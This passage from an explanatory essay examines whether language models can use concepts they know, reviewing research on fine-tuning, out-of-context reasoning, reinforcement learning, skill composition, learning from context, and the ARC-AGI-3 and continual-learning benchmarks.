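
The model could recite these definitions, and it could encode messages containing the unused symbols when the definition was in its prompt. Without the definition in its prompt, it scored close to zero on those messages, although it could encode other symbols from the same codebook. In this very simple case, practice had made only the practised parts of the definition usable, much as Anderson's theory would predict for a person learning a skill.

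A test of reversals gave a similar result. Researchers trained a model on 20,000 facts and on the reversals of 19,800 of them. The model had ample evidence that such facts work in both directions, and it could reverse facts given in the prompt, but its accuracy on the remaining 200 reversals was close to zero. The reversal curse was therefore still present in 2025 in standard models trained from scratch. Neither this study nor the one on Gemini covers the leading models of 2026, so they do not show how severe the problem is now.

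Lampinen and colleagues largely solved both problems by adding a relevant training document to the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, so that the model could use the original information for a new purpose. An agent that navigated mazes also became better at finding objects it had passed but never been trained to find. It still did much worse with these than with familiar goals, probably because it had to plan a whole route instead of retrieving a single fact.

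The model also had to learn how to use a document in the prompt. When no training example contained both a piece of information and a use of it, accuracy with retrieved documents was only about 12 per cent for reversals and 6 per cent for codebooks. If the same is true of real concepts, a textbook chapter that defines an idea and then works through a problem may teach a model more than the same definition and problem in separate places.

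The remedy depends on what the researchers call an oracle, which identifies the relevant document. They deliberately leave open how a real system would find that document. The oracle serves the same purpose as the hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, but a deployed model that searches its own notes has no such help.

### Working out what no document states

Models can sometimes go well beyond what is stated in their training text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five mystery cities with names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the mystery cities, and no training document identified a mystery city or described life there.

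Together, the distances imply that City 50337 is Paris. The model could identify the city as Paris, place it in France, and name foods people commonly ate there, all without a chain of thought or any of the distances in its prompt. Training had connected the new name to what the model had already learnt about Paris, so the model could use the new knowledge to answer questions very different from those in training.

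The researchers found similar abilities in four other tasks. For example, models that saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed mathematical function could often write down its definition and work backwards from an output to an input. Others learnt from individual coin tosses whether a coin was biased. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues, especially because GPT-3.5 did better after fine-tuning than with examples in its prompt. But the comparison favoured fine-tuning, which used up to 32,000 relevant examples, while the prompt contained at most 200 and the model could not reason in writing about them. Treutlein and colleagues also chose tasks to show what fine-tuning could do, and do not claim that it is generally better.

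A possible explanation for the difference between the two sets of results is that models learn what helps them predict their training text. Each mystery city appeared in about 5,000 documents with distances to many different places. Treating City 50337 as another name for Paris helps to predict all of those distances. By contrast, knowing that Uriah Hawthorne is the answer to a question about *Abyssal Melodies* does not help to predict sentences that always begin with his name. This explanation fits the experiments, but none of them tested it directly.

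The ability was also unreliable. The model failed completely on some mathematical functions. In the city task, its average error was 283 kilometres for distances to faraway cities like those in training, and larger for nearby cities. It could name the city and its food but still estimate its distance from nearby cities poorly. The researchers suggest that the model had trouble producing distances outside the range it was trained on.

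In a later study by Cook and colleagues (2025), models read a function's code during training and could then carry out the function without seeing the code. This looks like turning a stated procedure into a skill. Lampinen and colleagues discuss the study and reply that success rates in such studies are usually low, and that the models in an earlier experiment could have relied on chains of association. They accept that it is unclear what separates the successful cases from the unsuccessful ones, and that the variety of the training data probably makes a difference.

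Good predictions do not always mean that a model has found the underlying rule. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions accurately. In Newton's theory, these paths follow from a single law of gravity,

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²,

where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A model that had organised its knowledge around this law should learn to predict forces easily. But when the researchers fine-tuned it to do so and looked for a formula that matched its predictions, they did not recover Newton's law.

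The model had probably found other regularities that were good enough for predicting orbits. This was a reasonable solution to its task, and Kepler did something similar when he described the shape of planetary orbits long before Newton explained them. The model was also trained only on orbits, not on physics textbooks. But the experiment does show that accurate prediction is weak evidence that a model has the concept behind the pattern. A model that had learnt Newton's law could also use it to calculate the path of a comet or a cannonball.

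### Which thoughts can a model use freely?

Even when a concept is active inside a model, the model may not be able to use it for every purpose. Psychologists make a similar distinction for people. Most of what the brain does is automatic, like adjusting posture, but people can describe some of their thoughts, hold them in mind and use them to solve problems. According to global workspace theory, this is because a small part of the brain's activity is available to many other processes at once.

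Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that language models have something that works similarly. They use a method called the Jacobian lens to look for internal activity that is ready to be put into words. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures the average effect of internal activity on the model's later output across many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*).

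The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They argue that the model can report these representations and use them flexibly in deliberate reasoning, but that most of its processing is automatic and cannot be reported or used in this way. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers, between those that read the input and those that choose the next word.

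This could help explain why a model can hold information that it does not use. The Jacobian lens selects representations by their effects, unlike the probes that Sobotka and colleagues used on models playing games, so it is better suited to finding representations that a model could use. But nobody has shown that the unused beliefs in those games lay outside the J-space.

The result is also recent and comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic invited the outside opinions in its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace*. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory the work draws on, exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers as the paper changed. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, which is useful but much less than an independent replication of the main claim.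 It adds that the findings do not settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

The lens may also miss some useful representations. It averages over many contexts, so it could overlook one that matters a lot in a few unusual situations. A concept that is hard to express in a word or two might also be difficult to identify.

The most informative experiment on unprompted use would track a concept the model already knows as it works through a realistic problem. Researchers could give a model the minutes of the manager's meeting and check whether the idea of a sunk cost entered the J-space before the model gave its advice. If the idea did enter and the advice was still bad, the model would have retrieved the concept but failed to use it. If the advice was bad and the idea never entered, the model would have failed to retrieve what it had learnt.

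## Does reinforcement learning teach a model to use what it already knows?

Pretraining teaches a model to continue texts about sunk costs, but the model never has to make a decision and find out whether it was good. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes closer to this, because it rewards the model for the results of its own attempts. In Anderson's account of human skill, people turn facts into usable rules by solving problems, so RL might teach a model when to apply a concept, which a definition doesn't specify.

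Most of this practice is in mathematics and programming, because software can check the answers. Exam problems rarely name the method they require, so the model also gets some practice in choosing one.

### One update, step by step

A problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition concerns a town of 900 people. In the town, 195 people own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade, and everyone owns a bag of sweets. If 437 people own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three, how many own all four?

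The solution is to count possessions instead of people. The four ownership figures add up to 2,024. Counting one possession per resident gives 900, and the people with two, three or four things add one, two or three more each. If *x* people own all four,

2024 = 900 + 437 + 2 × 234 + 3*x*,

so *x* = 73.

In a common form of RL called group relative policy optimization, the model writes several attempts at the same problem. Suppose it writes four and only one ends in 73. That attempt earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The training software then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

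advantage = (its reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make the words of the correct attempt more likely and those of the other three less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Each adjustment is small, and the process repeats over many problems.

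If three of the four attempts had been correct, each correct attempt would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so rare successes have the largest effect. If all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learnt nothing from the problem, so it can improve only on problems that it sometimes solves.

The reward also depends only on the final answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a solution to this problem as an example of correct reasoning by a model before RL, but the model made two mistakes that cancelled out. It used 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. RL would have rewarded this attempt as much as a flawless one.

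### More ability or more reliability?

Yue and colleagues wanted to know whether RL gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. They compared models before and after RL using pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

RL can make a model more reliable while reducing the number of problems it can solve. For example, a model might have a 10 per cent chance of solving each of two problems before RL, then an 80 per cent chance on the first and no chance on the second afterwards. Its average pass@1 would rise from 10 to 40 per cent. But with 50 attempts per problem, the original model would score 99.5 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) and the trained one only 50 per cent.

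Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, before RL and after 450 training steps.

| Problems | One attempt, before → after | 256 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 9.9% → 42.5% | 67.2% → 64.3% |
| New, from the same collection | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% |
| New, from an easier collection | 34.5% → 76.3% | 96.2% → 95.4% |

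The original model solved 23 of 30 competition problems at least once. A version that another group had trained with reinforcement learning (RL) solved 19, all of them among those 23. The researchers conclude that this kind of RL makes models better at finding solutions already within their reach, but does not teach them new ways of reasoning. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did raise its scores, even when it was allowed many attempts at each problem.

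Even if this is right, RL can still make a model better at using concepts it already knows. A model that finds the right method once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is correct. After RL, the model succeeded on its first attempt almost three times as often on new problems from the same collection. But it improved more on the problems it had practised, so some of what it learnt was specific to them.

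The claim that RL adds no ability is less secure, because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer by luck. The researchers checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest competition problems, and judged that the original model had reasoned correctly at least once on five out of six. Six problems is a small sample, and the two cancelling errors show how easily a bad solution can pass. But the researchers found the same pattern on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing.

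The losses at 256 attempts were also small, and one of the six RL methods in the study produced slight gains on all three sets of problems. None of the models had more than 32 billion weights, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result. Researchers still disagree. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues that RL constrains models, while *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take them beyond their original abilities.

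### Putting two skills together

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed reply in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They suggest that RL puts little pressure on a model to learn anything new when it can already solve the training problems in a few tries. To test this, they invented a task that no model could have seen.

Researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to use 25 functions that have meaningless names and change a string of characters. For example, func_16 removes adjacent duplicate characters and func_15 puts each character in brackets. Applying func_16 to "aab" gives "ab", and then applying func_15 gives "«a»«b»". The model first learnt each function separately from worked examples. It then practised with some of the functions, seeing only their names, and the researchers tested it on combinations of the others.

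| Second stage of training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| RL on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions for pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |

RL on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90 per cent, but the model still could not combine them. It needed to practise combining them through its own rewarded attempts. Practice with pairs also raised accuracy on combinations of four functions from 1 to 15 per cent.

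On harder problems, the benefit also grew with the number of attempts. With five functions, the model that had practised combinations led the original by 4 percentage points on one attempt and by about 25 on 1,024. With one or two functions, its lead shrank as the attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues would expect. RL therefore seems to help most when a model knows all the parts but can rarely put them together. Putting them together more reliably is a new ability in one sense, but it is also a way of using what the model already knows.

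Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models had no RL on this game. A model that had learnt its basic skills by fine-tuning solved 17 per cent of the puzzles with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and RL that included pairs of functions raised it to 35 per cent. The same RL with pairs did not help a model that lacked the basic skills of Countdown. Even the best model solved only about 6 per cent of puzzles with four numbers.

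Other experiments also suggest that models need to practise combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL made models good at separate mathematical skills, but the models usually failed when a problem required two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that models may not learn to combine skills by practising each one separately.

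The result also holds for ordinary mathematics problems joined so that the answer to one is needed for the next. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights solved 69 per cent of three-part problems after RL on pairs, compared with 40 per cent after RL on separate problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent.

By contrast, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL on problems with three to five parts helped only if the model had already seen two-part examples in fine-tuning. This may be because a model that starts with longer problems can fail every attempt, which leaves it no reward to learn from. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, so some attempts earned a reward.

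The form of the combination also affects how soon models learn it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models learnt to solve Countdown puzzles sooner when the operations were split evenly between the two sides, as in (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*), than when one step was nested inside another. The models continued to have trouble with expressions such as *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)), where most of the operations are on the right.

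These tasks mainly test prompted use. The string problems state which functions to apply and in what order. A Countdown player has to choose the operations, but doesn't need to notice that arithmetic is relevant.

### Practising with the concept in view

In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to choose the right concept as well as apply it. They took 236 concepts and 140 multiple-choice exercises from a Chinese textbook on linear algebra. When GPT-4o failed an exercise because of a conceptual error, they asked it to describe the concept involved, and its description was usually correct.

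This shows that a model can fail to use a concept it can explain, but not how often this happens, because the researchers started with GPT-4o's failures instead of the concepts it could define.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether models gave the same answer when the options appeared in a different order. Qwen2-Math-7B answered 74 per cent of new quiz questions correctly, but only 46 per cent correctly in all four orders. They see this as evidence that the model relied on superficial cues. But if its errors had been independent across orders, it would have got only 30 per cent right in all four (0.743⁴), so ordinary unreliability could explain the drop.

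The researchers generated 1,110 quiz questions from the textbook's concepts and trained models on them in three ways. The simplest was ordinary RL. In the second, when all four attempts in an update failed, the software added a description of the concept to the prompt, generated new attempts, and replaced some of the failures with them. These new attempts also earned a bonus of 0.4.

The third method likewise started when every attempt had failed. The model wrote a solution with the concept in the prompt, and training then made its predictions without the concept more like its predictions with it. The software added a penalty,

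λ × Σ D[P(next word | concept, problem) ‖ P(next word | problem)],

to the quantity that training reduces. Here D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, the sum covers every word in the solution, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both sets of probabilities also take account of the solution so far.

The concept works like the hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, except that the model gets it only in training, not in the test. Before training, Qwen2-Math-7B solved 65 of the 140 textbook exercises. It solved 71 after ordinary RL, 73 after the second method and 78 after the third. For each exercise, the model's most common answer in 21 attempts was the one counted.

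The best score on a set of olympiad problems rose from 28.7 to 34.5 per cent. Ordinary RL on the same quizzes reached 33.9 per cent, so practising on the quizzes accounted for most of that gain. On TheoremQA, which tests the use of scientific theorems, the third method raised the score from 34.6 to 44.2 per cent. Fine-tuning without RL reached the same score but made the model worse on most other tests.

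Three other models improved much less, gaining 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on average with the second method and doing worse on some tests. There was also little sign of progress outside mathematics. On a broader exam that includes physics, chemistry and computer science, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 72.9 per cent before training and between 72.6 and 73.1 per cent afterwards.

To find out whether the model was choosing concepts better, Gao and colleagues read its solutions to 19 exercises that both concept-based methods had solved but the original model or ordinary RL had not. For ten of the exercises, both solutions used the right concept without signs of guessing or shortcuts. This is encouraging, but they chose these exercises because the concept-based methods had solved them. They also found that irrelevant concepts in the prompt misled the models trained with these methods less often.

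### Does reasoning close the knowing-doing gap?

Schmied and colleagues found that RL made small models explore more in a gambling game, but they did not measure the knowing-doing gap before and after training. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares this gap in standard and reasoning versions of several models. Developers usually train reasoning versions with more RL, but the versions may differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about training.

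Their 1,076 tasks fall into three groups. Some require an outside tool, such as a source of live data; some need only abilities the model already has, such as translation; and some require both. Each model first stated which tools it would need, without doing the task. In a separate test, it did the task and could use tools as it wished. The researchers define the directional gap as

(share of tasks where it judged correctly but acted wrongly) − (share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly).

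On tasks that required tools, this gap was 42.58 percentage points in the standard Qwen3-235B and 1.96 in its reasoning version. It did not narrow in the same way elsewhere.

| Tasks | Version | Judged correctly, acted wrongly | Judged wrongly, acted correctly | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tools only | Standard | 43.87% | 1.29% | +42.58 |
| | Reasoning | 4.31% | 2.35% | +1.96 |
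| Both | Standard | 3.80% | 8.15% | −4.35 |
| | Reasoning | 4.17% | 13.33% | −9.16 |
| The model's own abilities only | Standard | 1.76% | 38.94% | −37.18 |
| | Reasoning | 19.85% | 13.57% | +6.28 |

A model can have a directional gap near zero without acting on its judgements, because the two kinds of mismatch can cancel out. The gap also leaves out tasks where the model is wrong both times, which made up 80 per cent of the mixed tasks even for the reasoning version.

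A more informative measure is how often a model acts wrongly after judging correctly. This share fell from 45 to 4 per cent for tasks that required tools, but rose from 22 to 81 per cent for tasks that required none. The reasoning version was better at judging that it needed no tool, but usually used one anyway.

A greater readiness to use tools could explain both changes. The reasoning version acted correctly more often than the standard version when a tool was necessary (95 against 55 per cent), but less often when it was not (18 against 45 per cent). The standard version's apparent knowledge may also have been partly a habit of listing tools. Its judgements were correct for 97 per cent of the tasks that required tools, but for only 8 per cent of those that did not. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps the model turn a correct judgement into the right action, but this does not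 fit the reasoning version's worse results on tasks that needed no tools.

Using an unnecessary tool often just wastes time, and the reasoning version still completed 93 per cent of those tasks successfully. But reasoning does not reliably close the gap in other models either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a gap of 44.51 points on tasks that required tools, and GPT-5 had a gap of 72.55 points on the mixed tasks.

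### When no program can check the answer

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to decisions like the wholesale manager's. It might take a year to see whether cancelling the stock-control system worked, and even a sensible decision can turn out badly. Developers could instead have another model judge the advice, or reward the manager's AI adviser for using the right concept.

Gao and colleagues tried the second approach in mathematics. They added a bonus to the usual reward for a correct answer whenever a copy of the model judged that an attempt had used the target concept correctly. The model trained with the bonus scored lower than one trained with ordinary RL on four of seven tests, the same on two and higher on one. A stronger judge might do better, but a reward for mentioning sunk costs could teach a model to mention them where they do not matter.

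Practice on problems with checkable answers probably carries over in part to other tasks. The Countdown results suggest that a model can learn a general habit of working through several steps and then use it in a new task, if it already has the necessary skills. Recognising that a remark in a meeting is about sunk costs depends more on the particular situation, and none of these studies tested whether training on checkable problems makes a model better at noticing concepts in such situations. The small and uneven gains outside the practised material are a reason to expect much less improvement in this kind of recognition than in mathematics or programming.

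## Can a deployed model master a concept it has just met?

A model finishes its training before it starts work at a firm, and the firm will have concepts that no training text contains. Suppose a wholesale firm calls an order "soft" while the customer can still cancel it for free, and counts only half of each soft order when it forecasts demand. A new employee reads this in the staff handbook. After a few weeks, she can recognise a soft order from an email in which the customer only asks to keep his options open until Friday.

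The model's weights are fixed, so whatever it learns about soft orders has to reach it as text. The simplest method is to put the handbook in the prompt. For the rest of the session, the model is like an employee with the handbook open on her desk and a transcript of everything she has done that day, which is more than most people would remember. When the session ends, the model loses the transcript, including how it resolved any difficult cases.

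The harness can let the model save notes and load them into the next session. The model then has no other memory of the job, and the notes contain only what seemed worth writing down at the time. The firm can also keep its old emails and decisions in an archive that the model can search, but the model has to realise that there is something to search for, whereas an employee's memory often prompts her to look.

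Programmers can also change the harness so that the definition of a soft order appears whenever the model handles a new order. Firms give their staff checklists for the same reason. The reminder may work very well, but it relies on the programmer, rather than the model, to recognise when the concept is relevant.

In Anderson's theory, people turn a stated rule into a strong habit through practice. None of these methods does this for a model. After a thousand soft orders, the model may have better notes, but it still reads them with the same weights.

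### Learning from a manual

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models learn from material they are given. Experts wrote 500 contexts, such as the laws of a fictional country, the manual for a new product or the records of an experiment, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. They invented some of the material, created some by altering real facts and definitions, and took the rest from specialised or very recent sources. Models had to read an average of about 10,400 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 words. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks, so almost every success came from what the model had just read.

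The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1 per cent, and the ten averaged 17.2 per cent. The models did worst when they had to discover a pattern in data or reason about a simulated environment, where they averaged 11.8 per cent. All ten date from 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since.

The marking was also severe. Each task had an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and an answer had to meet all of them. If a model met each criterion independently with probability *q*, it would solve a typical task with probability *q*¹⁶·⁶. GPT-5.1's score would then correspond to

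*q* = 0.237^(1/16.6) ≈ 0.92.

The true share of criteria it met is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in the harder tasks, but a model could meet most of the criteria and still fail three quarters of the tasks. GPT-5.1 also marked the answers. Human checkers agreed with more than 90 per cent of its judgements in a sample of 100 answers, but this is weaker evidence of reliable marking than it may seem, because a marker that failed every answer would have been right about 83 per cent of the time.

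The criteria do seem to have been fair in another respect, because the models had usually been given the information they needed to meet them. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) checked the origin of 17,502 of the requirements and traced 95.5 per cent to the task or its context. Most were stated outright, and only 0.4 per cent could not be derived from the material.

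Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and one answer could fail in several ways. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55 per cent of its failures and misused it in 62 per cent. It broke formatting instructions in 35 per cent, which may have little to do with understanding the new concept. The better models ignored the material less often than the weaker ones, but all ten misused it in 60 to 66 per cent of their failures. The better models seem to be stronger mainly at identifying what is relevant (the fourth demand), and much less so at combining it correctly with the rest of the task (the fifth).

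Both problems appear in a task about a drone delivery service. The model had to convert a request into commands, using only the functions described in a manual. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and demanded a function that would override the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro met two of the four criteria. It correctly refused, because the manual describes no such function, but its alternative plan left out the compulsory request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone or its destination.

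Performance also depended on how a task used the new material. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks that involved finding and applying an explicit law or regulation. They did much worse at giving legal advice, which required weighing evidence and deciding which principles applied, and one model scored over 25 percentage points lower. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Twelve methods for making better use of the context also brought limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt, according to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*.

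Dou and colleagues say that people learn this way naturally. People do learn from manuals, but a novice who had just read 8,000 words on an unfamiliar legal system would also overlook things, and would often fail a test that allowed no omissions.

### Games without instructions

A new employee also learns by trying things, often before anyone has explained them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), an interactive successor to the ARC grid puzzles, tests this kind of learning with 135 small games that the foundation's studio designed. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

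The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the fact that some things pursue goals. Each has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later ones combine what the player has learnt so far. Most of the games are private. They are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so that practising on the public games is of limited use.

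Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. It is in this sense that the foundation says people can solve 100 per cent of the games. An average person would not necessarily solve them all, although many of the games were completed by six or more of the ten people who tried them.

Scores depend on the number of actions a player takes. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they used and takes the middle person as the baseline. If that person needed *h* actions and the model needed *a*, the model's score for the level is

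(*h* ÷ *a*)²,

with a cap slightly above 1 for models that beat the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions therefore scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1 per cent. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count as actions. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, out of a total of 15.

Suppose a model completes three of the five levels, matching the baseline on the first and taking twice as many actions on the other two. Its score for the game is

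(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 0.15,

or 15 per cent. The final score is the average over all the games, and it cannot exceed 100 per cent.

At the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model, 0.50 per cent, according to the paper's April revision. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 per cent and GPT-5.4 0.20 per cent. A model that completed only the introductory level of every game, as efficiently as the baseline, would have scored 6.7 per cent (1 ÷ 15).

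These models could sometimes play well once someone had given them a strategy. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. The harness probably worked like Gick and Holyoak's hint, helping only when it suited the problem.

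### Remembering one's own reasoning

Scores rose quickly over the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. OpenAI then argued that the test understated its models' abilities. In the foundation's harness, a model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

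OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the company kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with a summary, a process called compaction. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the same games. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it used the easier, public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply that it uses the same settings for every developer to keep the comparison fair.

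The foundation has since tested both arrangements itself. In its Standard harness, the model works from notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts the record when it grows long. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best score on the 55 games reserved for testing commercial models was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

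| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made a large difference with the Standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter. The model did better at its lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest with the Standard harness. It could clearly work out the rules of these games, but without its earlier reasoning it probably had to work many of them out again, and sometimes failed. For games that Astra solved both ways, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

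This is a warning about agents that rely on their own notes. Astra's notes were precise, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for moving coloured mechanisms, but they left out information it needed. A good summary can preserve what matters, since compaction also replaces old text with a summary and scores stayed near 100 per cent with it. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness also puts them in an unfamiliar situation. A model that had practised writing notes for a reader with no memory might lose much less.

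With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The baseline is the median person among those who finished the level, so the average tester did worse than the baseline. The comparison is limited because the model kept a written record of its reasoning, while the human testers had no scratch pad. The model's best run also cost about $342 per game ($18,817 ÷ 55), while the testers were paid about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it.

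Newer models have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent and GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent in November. The list does not give the harness for each score. GPT-6's score of 99.95 per cent is consistent with the Provider Adapter, while GPT-5.6's score comes from the older harness. Part of the rise since July is therefore due to the change of harness.

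A model can do well on the older puzzles, where the examples are laid out in advance, and still be poor at learning by exploration. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, solves 96.5 per cent of the original ARC puzzles and 81.7 per cent of the harder second set, but scores only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

Developers may also have trained their newer models on similar games. The foundation believes that this happened with the two earlier sets of puzzles, by accident or on purpose. While solving one of those puzzles, Gemini 3 referred to the correct colours for numbers in the grid, although its prompt never mentioned colours. A model is unlikely to have memorised the private games, but it could have practised exploring small grid worlds. It would still have to work out the rules of each private game for itself, and the best models now do this in fewer moves than most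 people.

That is strong evidence that a deployed model can learn a new set of rules within a session and use them. The evidence applies to games that people can finish in about 20 minutes, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. The firm's soft orders are simpler than most of these games, but they arrive among hundreds of other emails, and it may be weeks before anyone learns that a forecast was wrong.

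### From one session to the next

In another test, Astra could write and run programs as it played. For a game with a maze, guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find a route, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. A saved program has an advantage over a written note because it can carry out a rule without the model having to interpret it again, which makes it closer to one of Anderson's productions. An agent could keep such programs and use them in later sessions if it recognised when they applied.

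*Continual Learning Bench*, from the training-data company Snorkel AI, tests whether systems improve over a sequence of related tasks. Snorkel gave 12 systems 301 tasks in six sequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 using in-context learning earned the highest average reward, 0.196, and its measured gain from experience was 0.241. GPT-5.4 came second with a reward of 0.189 and a smaller gain, also 0.189. Running Sonnet 4.6 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming agents, produced the same gain of 0.241 but a slightly lower reward, and it cost more ($38.60 instead of $30.43). Agents can therefore benefit from earlier tasks without any change to their weights, and in this case running the model in more elaborate software did not increase the benefit.

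The alternative is to keep training the model after its release. Entrants in the ARC contests have done this on a very small scale with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on a puzzle's examples before the model answers it. In 2024 the technique helped one system reach 53.5 per cent on the private set of original puzzles. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, had scored about 20 per cent by searching through combinations of operations written by people. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 contest, which used the harder second set, with 24 per cent. The team used test-time training and artificial practice puzzles with a model of only 4 billion weights.

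These systems differed in many ways, so the scores do not show how much the weight updates contributed. The updates also only had to help with the puzzle at hand, whereas a firm would want its model to remember soft orders for years without getting worse at anything else.

Further training can damage a model's earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The damage depends partly on the training method. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a mathematical model lost more of its other abilities after fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues cite the risk of forgetting and the cost of training as reasons to supply new knowledge in the prompt instead.

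Allen-Zhu and Li's results with unvaried biographies suggest that a single page of the handbook would also be poor training material. The firm would have to rewrite its definition in many ways, add worked examples, and then check that the model had not become worse at anything else. A new employee does something like this without special effort, by coming across soft orders in different emails over several weeks.

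### Do models lack practice at long tasks?

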